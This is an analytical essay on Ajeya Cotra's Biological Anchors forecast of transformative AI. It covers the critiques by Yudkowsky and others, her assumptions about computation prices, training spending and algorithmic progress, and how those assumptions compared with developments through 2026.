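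I find Cotra's criticism of the alternative more convincing than her defence of the anchors, because a quantity can be measurable and still have little to do with the question. METR's time horizons now also give forecasters a way to measure what AI can do, which they didn't have in 2021.

Filan's harder question was whether someone building the same model in 2050 would account for the algorithmic progress made by then. Cotra admits that her method would put the requirement in the same place whatever the year. A forecaster in 1960 could have started with her estimate, then predicted that better algorithms would cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 10 to 1,000 by 2020. But Cotra, starting in 2020, puts the requirement for 2020 where the forecaster put it for 1960, so they can't both be right. Her wide distribution allows for about ten years' progress, not sixty, and she says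 she couldn't have made so fine an adjustment in 2010.

Filan also likened the evolution anchor to nativism, the view in developmental psychology that much of the mind is inborn, and the lifetime anchor to the "blank slate" view that people learn nearly everything. Cotra had deliberately stayed out of that literature, which she expected to be a mess, and she doubts that it would settle the weights. The blank-slate view could be roughly right about behaviour and the lifetime anchor still too low, if people learn most of their specific behaviour using a very efficient learning algorithm that evolution took a long time to find.

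### Checks from other methods

Cotra compares her forecast with three other approaches. One is to survey experts, which averages many people's ideas of the vertical axis. The best survey she knew of was Katja Grace's 2017 survey of a few hundred machine learning researchers. As she recalled, they gave a 50% chance by 2050 or 2060 and 70% or 80% by the end of the century, close to her own figures. But small changes in the wording changed the answers a lot, so the agreement isn't strong evidence. She would like to see surveys that show people where their answers are inconsistent and let them revise.

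Another approach, semi-informative priors, starts from the position of someone who went into a cave in 1950, when AI research was starting, and knows only rough facts, such as how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. Cotra uses it as a sanity check and says a large divergence from her own forecast would worry her. There may have been one, since a commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a 2025 post by the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, recalls that Open Philanthropy's report on these priors gave a significantly later median than hers.

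The third check is economic history. Cotra's colleague David Roodman fitted a curve to growth over the last 5,000 to 10,000 years and found that accelerating growth fits the long run well, though not the last century. Economists asked to forecast growth to 2100 gave answers centred on about 2% a year, but nobody had prompted them with the long-run history. This check shows only that a tenfold speed-up in growth isn't absurd, and doesn't help predict when AI would cause one.

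### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky criticized the whole method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that engineers build things by completely different mechanisms from nature's, so the amount of computation a brain or evolution used doesn't constrain how much AI will need. He also expected someone to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. He thought AI would come sooner than Cotra did, though he gave few numbers. The only one Scott Alexander could cite in *Biological Anchors* came from an even-odds bet on 2030 that was not entirely serious.

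Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targeted assumptions the report explicitly doesn't make about how people will develop transformative AI. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees that the method has most of the specific weaknesses he has heard about. He still finds it useful because he sees it as a way to put limits on when transformative AI will arrive.

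Biology offers a reasonable argument for an upper limit on the computation needed. If evolution found intelligence with a certain amount of computation, then researchers whose methods are at least as good need no more than that, and better methods would get there sooner. But the limit has to include evolution's whole search, since computers passed Moravec's figure for the brain's speed long ago without reaching human-level AI. Only the evolution anchor is meant to cover that search, and it leaves out the computation needed to simulate an environment. An upper limit also doesn't rebut Yudkowsky, who expected AI sooner, and it can't support Cotra's estimate of a 20% chance by 2036.

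The commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, who had worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, offers a more modest defence. He calls this kind of forecast the worst there is "except all those other approaches". He says people have compared natural and artificial things in a few cases where they know the answer, and the gap between them "kinda sorta" holds. He admits that the support, an eight-page document, is thin, and suggests repeating the comparison with more objects and for earlier dates such as 1950 and 2000. I think this is the most useful suggestion in the dispute, because it would test the timelessness problem directly.

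### Who was right?

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander says a median in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and he mainly blames Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. He thinks the choice of anchors mattered little, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. The new paradigm he took Yudkowsky to be predicting hasn't appeared either, and scaling has mostly continued as expected. But he credits Yudkowsky with a good argument for earlier dates, which was that either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would find something better before the 2050s.

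A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that Yudkowsky was right. The critic argued that rough estimates work when each guess is off by a factor of two or so, because the errors partly cancel, but that one wildly wrong guess ruins the answer. Averaging several anchors doesn't help if the process that produced them is unsound. The critic took an anchor made up mostly of worms' nervous systems as a sign that the process was unsound, and thought it should have cast doubt on the other anchors. The critic also thinks something like Yudkowsky's paradigm shift did happen, when models began to improve by doing more computation while answering. A commenter disagreed, arguing that this soon costs more than hiring people and so brought only a one-off gain of about two years.

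Yudkowsky commented that any bureaucracy can get someone to write a 169-page report with graphs, and that the hard part is reaching a correct conclusion. That's a fair warning about impressive-looking reports. But transformative AI arriving early wouldn't show that he was right about biology, because Cotra's largest known error was in how fast algorithms would improve, which she didn't estimate from biology. So far he looks better on the date, but existing methods seem to have kept improving with more computation, which favors Cotra's view.

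Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, changed the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet to ones he believed and got a median of about 2030. If the same method can give 2030 or 2050, Yudkowsky asked him, why not admit that the intuition comes first? Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that they still play a central role.

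## When the computation becomes affordable

To get from the anchors to a date, Cotra forecasts the price of computation, spending on a single training run, and progress in algorithms. She spent much less time on these forecasts than on the anchors, and told Filan that the algorithms forecast is probably the worst of the three.

### The price of computation

Cotra assumes that the price of computation will halve every 2.5 years, a compromise between two trends. Until the mid-2000s, the amount of computation a dollar could buy doubled every one to two years, in line with Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years). From about 2008 to 2018, each doubling took three to four years.

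Cotra thought the slower trend was probably the better guide to the near future, but the faster one had lasted much longer and continued through more than one change in the underlying hardware. She didn't want to base a forecast for the next half-century on one slow decade. A technical adviser also told her that Nvidia's new A100 chip was a big improvement on its predecessor, and this improvement fitted a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years better than one of 3.5 years.

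Computation per dollar can't keep growing forever, so Cotra models it with a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Filan pointed out that such curves are hard to fit early on, because the exponential part contains very little information about the ceiling. Cotra said computation per dollar had improved by 12 orders of magnitude over the last 75 years, and she guessed it would improve by another six over the next 80. Silicon chips seem to have little room left to improve, but other technologies, such as computing with light, might continue the progress. In her spreadsheet, a dollar buys 4×10^17 FLOP in 2025 and can never buy more than 10^24.

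*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that this is too optimistic. Its author finds the argument from the older trend weak and the argument from a single new chip even weaker. He or she expects the price to halve every three to four years or more slowly, and gives about an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones are too optimistic. Over 25 years, though, halving every 3.5 years instead of 2.5 would make computation about 140 times cheaper instead of 1,000 times. This difference is less than one order of magnitude, which is small compared with the spread in the training requirement.

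One reply to that post notes that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles roughly every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost the world's entire annual output by about 2080. Another reader answered that newer factories also produce far more, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. The first reader agreed that smaller factories were possible but expected them to be much less efficient. If the first reader is right, the trend has to slow eventually, but mostly in the later part of Cotra's forecast.

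### How much someone would pay

Filan asked how anyone could forecast spending without knowing what the money would buy, since a company might pay a billion dollars for AGI but not for a failed attempt at it. Cotra said her figures assume that people believe they have "a good shot at some crazy AI system" but are not sure of getting one.

The most expensive published training run in 2020 had cost about $1 million. Cotra expected spending on the largest run to keep doubling every few months and reach $1 billion by 2025. She then expected it to double every two years or so until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, around 2050, and after that to grow with that economy at 3% a year.

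In the interview, Cotra gives the doubling time after 2025 as 2.5 years, but the spreadsheet has 2. Hadshar explains in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that Cotra arrived at 2 years for the period from 2025 to 2040 and expected growth to slow as spending approached the ceiling. The 2.5 is probably a rough average.

She got the two-year figure by working backwards from what companies could afford. The big technology companies each had around $100 billion in cash and could borrow several hundred billion more, so she thought one of them might spend low hundreds of billions on a single training run by 2040. She based the ceiling on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which suggest that a government might spend about 0.75% of GDP a year for four years. Transformative AI would probably be worth more, so she raised this to 1% a year for five years, or 5% of one year's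 GDP for the whole project. She assumed the project would cost five times as much as its final training run, which leaves 1% of GDP for the run.

Some readers told Cotra that nobody would ever spend a trillion dollars on a training run, while others said transformative AI would be worth far more than that. Filan noted that spending could rise by at most another two orders of magnitude beyond a trillion dollars, since nobody can spend more than all of GDP. With more time, Cotra would have modelled how much of the profit a company could keep, who would lend it the money, and how much uncertainty would remain when it had to decide.

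### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra's main source on algorithms was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI. They took six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it did as well as AlexNet, the best model of 2012, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months.

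The other source was Katja Grace's 2013 report on algorithmic progress in six domains, including games and factoring. Cotra did not examine it in detail, because most of it was not about machine learning and its results were hard to convert into the measure she wanted. She relied on a colleague's summary, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months.

She then assumed slower progress than either source suggested, with halving times of 2 to 3.5 years depending on the anchor. Alexander quotes her reasoning at length in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. She argued that researchers can work directly to reduce the computation needed to reach a well-defined benchmark, but couldn't do the same for a transformative model because nobody had trained one. Progress would have to carry over from other tasks, and it might depend on separate advances in vision, language and movement. She warned that there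 was "massive room for judgment" and expected many readers to change her numbers.

The algorithmic forecasts also level off, after a total improvement of one to five orders of magnitude. Cotra gave the anchors that require less computation less room to improve, because she assumed they were already closer to the best possible. She told Filan that she had made these limits up with "basically nothing to go on". She did not think this mattered much for the early years, because all her curves level off after about 2060.

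Mathematicians can sometimes prove a limit on how much an algorithm can improve. Cotra described a grantee who was tracing the history of important algorithms and, where possible, comparing them with the theoretical best. For example, sorting a list of N items by comparing them provably takes a number of steps that grows at least as fast as N log N. Existing algorithms already achieve that rate, so only constant factors and approximations are left to improve. Nobody has a comparable proof for training a neural network.

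### From 2025 to 2050

According to the spreadsheet, a dollar buys 4×10^17 FLOP in 2025 and the largest training run costs $1 billion, so the run uses 4×10^26 FLOP. The table extends this calculation to 2050 with rounded inputs. It uses $800 billion for spending, a figure Cotra mentions in the interview, and halves the computation needed every three years from 2020. It omits the levelling-off.

| | 2025 | 2050 |
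|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4×10^17 | 4×10^20 |
| Spending on one run | $1 billion | $800 billion |
| FLOP in that run | 4×10^26 | 3×10^32 |
| Gain from better algorithms since 2020 | 3 times | 1,000 times |
| Equivalent FLOP with 2020 methods | 10^27 | 3×10^35 |

The 2025 total is below the median of even the lifetime anchor, 10^28 FLOP. The 2050 total is ten times the median of the medium-horizon anchor but far below that of the long-horizon anchor, 10^38 FLOP. That puts the probability at around one half, and Hadshar reports that Cotra's full model gives about 46% for 2050.

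Between 2025 and 2050, cheaper hardware and higher spending each contribute nearly a factor of 1,000, and better algorithms contribute a factor of about 300.

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model adds little to the assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, someone will eventually be able to afford even a rerun of evolution, whatever the model's details. Alexander replies that this is only one of many background assumptions, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first, and that the model is still useful for calculating a date. He also thinks AGI will probably arrive before Moore's law breaks down.

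The comparison with a meteor is too generous, since the price of computation had already been falling more slowly for a decade when Cotra wrote. If it stopped falling in 2025, the equivalent total for 2050 would be 3×10^32 FLOP instead of 3×10^35. That is enough for the short-horizon anchor but far too little for the medium-horizon one. So nostalgebraist is right about the later dates and the anchors that require more computation, but the objection matters much less for the next 10 to 20 years, the period Open Philanthropy cared about most.

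### Changing the inputs

During the interview, Cotra changed several of these inputs in her spreadsheet and read out the results.

| Change | Effect on the probability |
|---|---|
| $100 billion available for a run today, instead of $1 billion | within five years: 3% to 10% |
| Spending doubles every year, instead of every 2.5 years | by 2036: 20% to 25% |
| No algorithmic progress | by 2036: 20% to 12%; by 2100: about 80% to 60% |

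Changing how fast spending doubles mostly affects the early years, because spending eventually reaches the same ceiling. It reaches that ceiling in about 2035 if it doubles every year, rather than about 2050, and in about 2070 if it doubles every three years. Cotra also tried raising the ceiling to 10% of GDP, which mostly affected the middle and later years.

Filan asked what would happen with no algorithmic progress, but not what would happen if progress were much faster than Cotra expected. She turned out to have underestimated how fast it would be.

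Cotra's three forecasts also have no probability distributions of their own. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thought this made the model overconfident. Alexander agreed, and suggested that with distributions Cotra could have run a formal sensitivity analysis, which would have shown that algorithmic progress was crucial. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* makes the same complaint and concludes that the true forecast should be wider and later. A reader replied that a wider forecast also makes very early dates more likely.

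The model does leave out real uncertainty, but that was a smaller problem than its wrong central values. Including the uncertainty would probably have widened the forecast only a little. Suppose the training requirement has a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, and the three forecasts together add an independent error with a standard deviation of two. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is √(25 + 4), or about 5.4 orders of magnitude.

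### What has happened since

Cotra's forecast of raw computation was accurate for the first five years. She expected the largest training run of 2025 to use 4×10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5×10^26. Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which is almost exactly the rate needed to get from 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to Cotra's figure for 2025.

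Some of this was luck. In her 2022 update, Cotra decided that computation was already about ten times cheaper than she had assumed, and she became less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025. At her revised price, a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $130 million. If that's roughly right, she had overestimated spending and underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy, and the two errors nearly cancelled.

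Cotra's bigger errors were in how fast she expected algorithms to improve and how sharply she expected growth to slow after 2025. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to her model, which adds the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. John Crox checked Davidson's assumptions against Epoch AI's data in 2025, and Alexander applies the results to Cotra's model too. On those figures, algorithms became 3 times more efficient each year, compared with the 1.3 times that Cotra and Davidson assumed, and effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year.

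Alexander writes that the forecast was for growth of 3.6 times a year, but that seems to be a mistake, because 3.6 is Epoch AI's figure for the growth in computation alone. Cotra expected spending after 2025 to double every two years, or grow 1.4 times a year, and the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, which adds a factor of 1.3. Together these make computation grow about 1.9 times a year, and her factor of 1.3 for algorithms brings the total to about 2.4. The forecast was therefore further off than Alexander's comparison suggests, and algorithms account for only a little more than half of the gap. Computation accounts for the rest.

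To explain why the estimate for algorithms was so low, Alexander points to later research which found that the measured pace of progress can vary by an order of magnitude between tasks. Researchers had already made the easy improvements on tasks like ImageNet, while there was still plenty of room for improvement at the frontier. Cotra's adjustment then moved her estimate further in the wrong direction, but even the original 16-month halving time would have given a rate of only about 1.7 times a year.

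Epoch AI attributes the threefold yearly fall in the cost of developing models to better training data as well as new techniques, so the figure doesn't measure algorithmic progress alone. It also describes today's models, and a transformative model might not benefit as much.

If this pace continued, Cotra's invented ceilings would matter much sooner than she expected. Algorithms that improved threefold a year from 2020 would gain five orders of magnitude, the most she allowed for any anchor, by about 2031. Effective compute growing 10.7 times a year would go from her 2025 level to her 2050 level in about eight years. But spending could not keep up that pace for long. Crox expected growth in computation to slow by around 2030, when building and running the necessary data centres would cost nearly $1 trillion. Chip supply was still growing quickly in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*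 reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, AI chips designed with Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters. Companies also use such chips to serve customers, so shipments don't show how fast individual training runs are growing.

Crox made two changes to Davidson's model, but Alexander mentions only the first, Epoch AI's growth rates, when he says that the model now gives AGI in 2030. The new growth rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also estimated that the AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which reduced the model's training requirement from 10^36 to 2×10^32 FLOP. With both changes, his central scenario reached full automation in 2027 or 2028, and his average across scenarios was about 2030. Better data on growth therefore explains about half of the shift, and the rest depends on a much more debatable judgement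 about what AI could already do. His date is also for AI that can do nearly all economic work, whereas Cotra's target is a tenfold increase in growth. AI could automate coding well before it meets either target.

Other forecasters did worse than Cotra on some of the same questions. Hadshar reports that in a 2022 tournament, a group of superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and spending to double only every 8.4 years after that. The real figure had passed $35 million by 2023. Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 when the group's median answers are used as inputs. The superforecasters were closer on algorithms, with a halving time of 1.6 years, but that question was about ImageNet.

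### Cotra's later dates

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. Hadshar lists three reasons why Cotra thought computation was so much cheaper. The A100 chip was two to three times as powerful as the one she had used as her reference, and large companies paid two to three times less than the rental prices she had looked up. Companies also used about half of their chips' theoretical speed during training, rather than the third she had assumed. Together these account for roughly the factor of ten. They lower the starting price without changing how fast it falls, so with her original halving time, computation would reach any given price about eight years earlier.

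By February 2026, Alexander thought Cotra's median was probably earlier than 2040. He said the dates then under discussion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mainly from people who expect present methods to fail.
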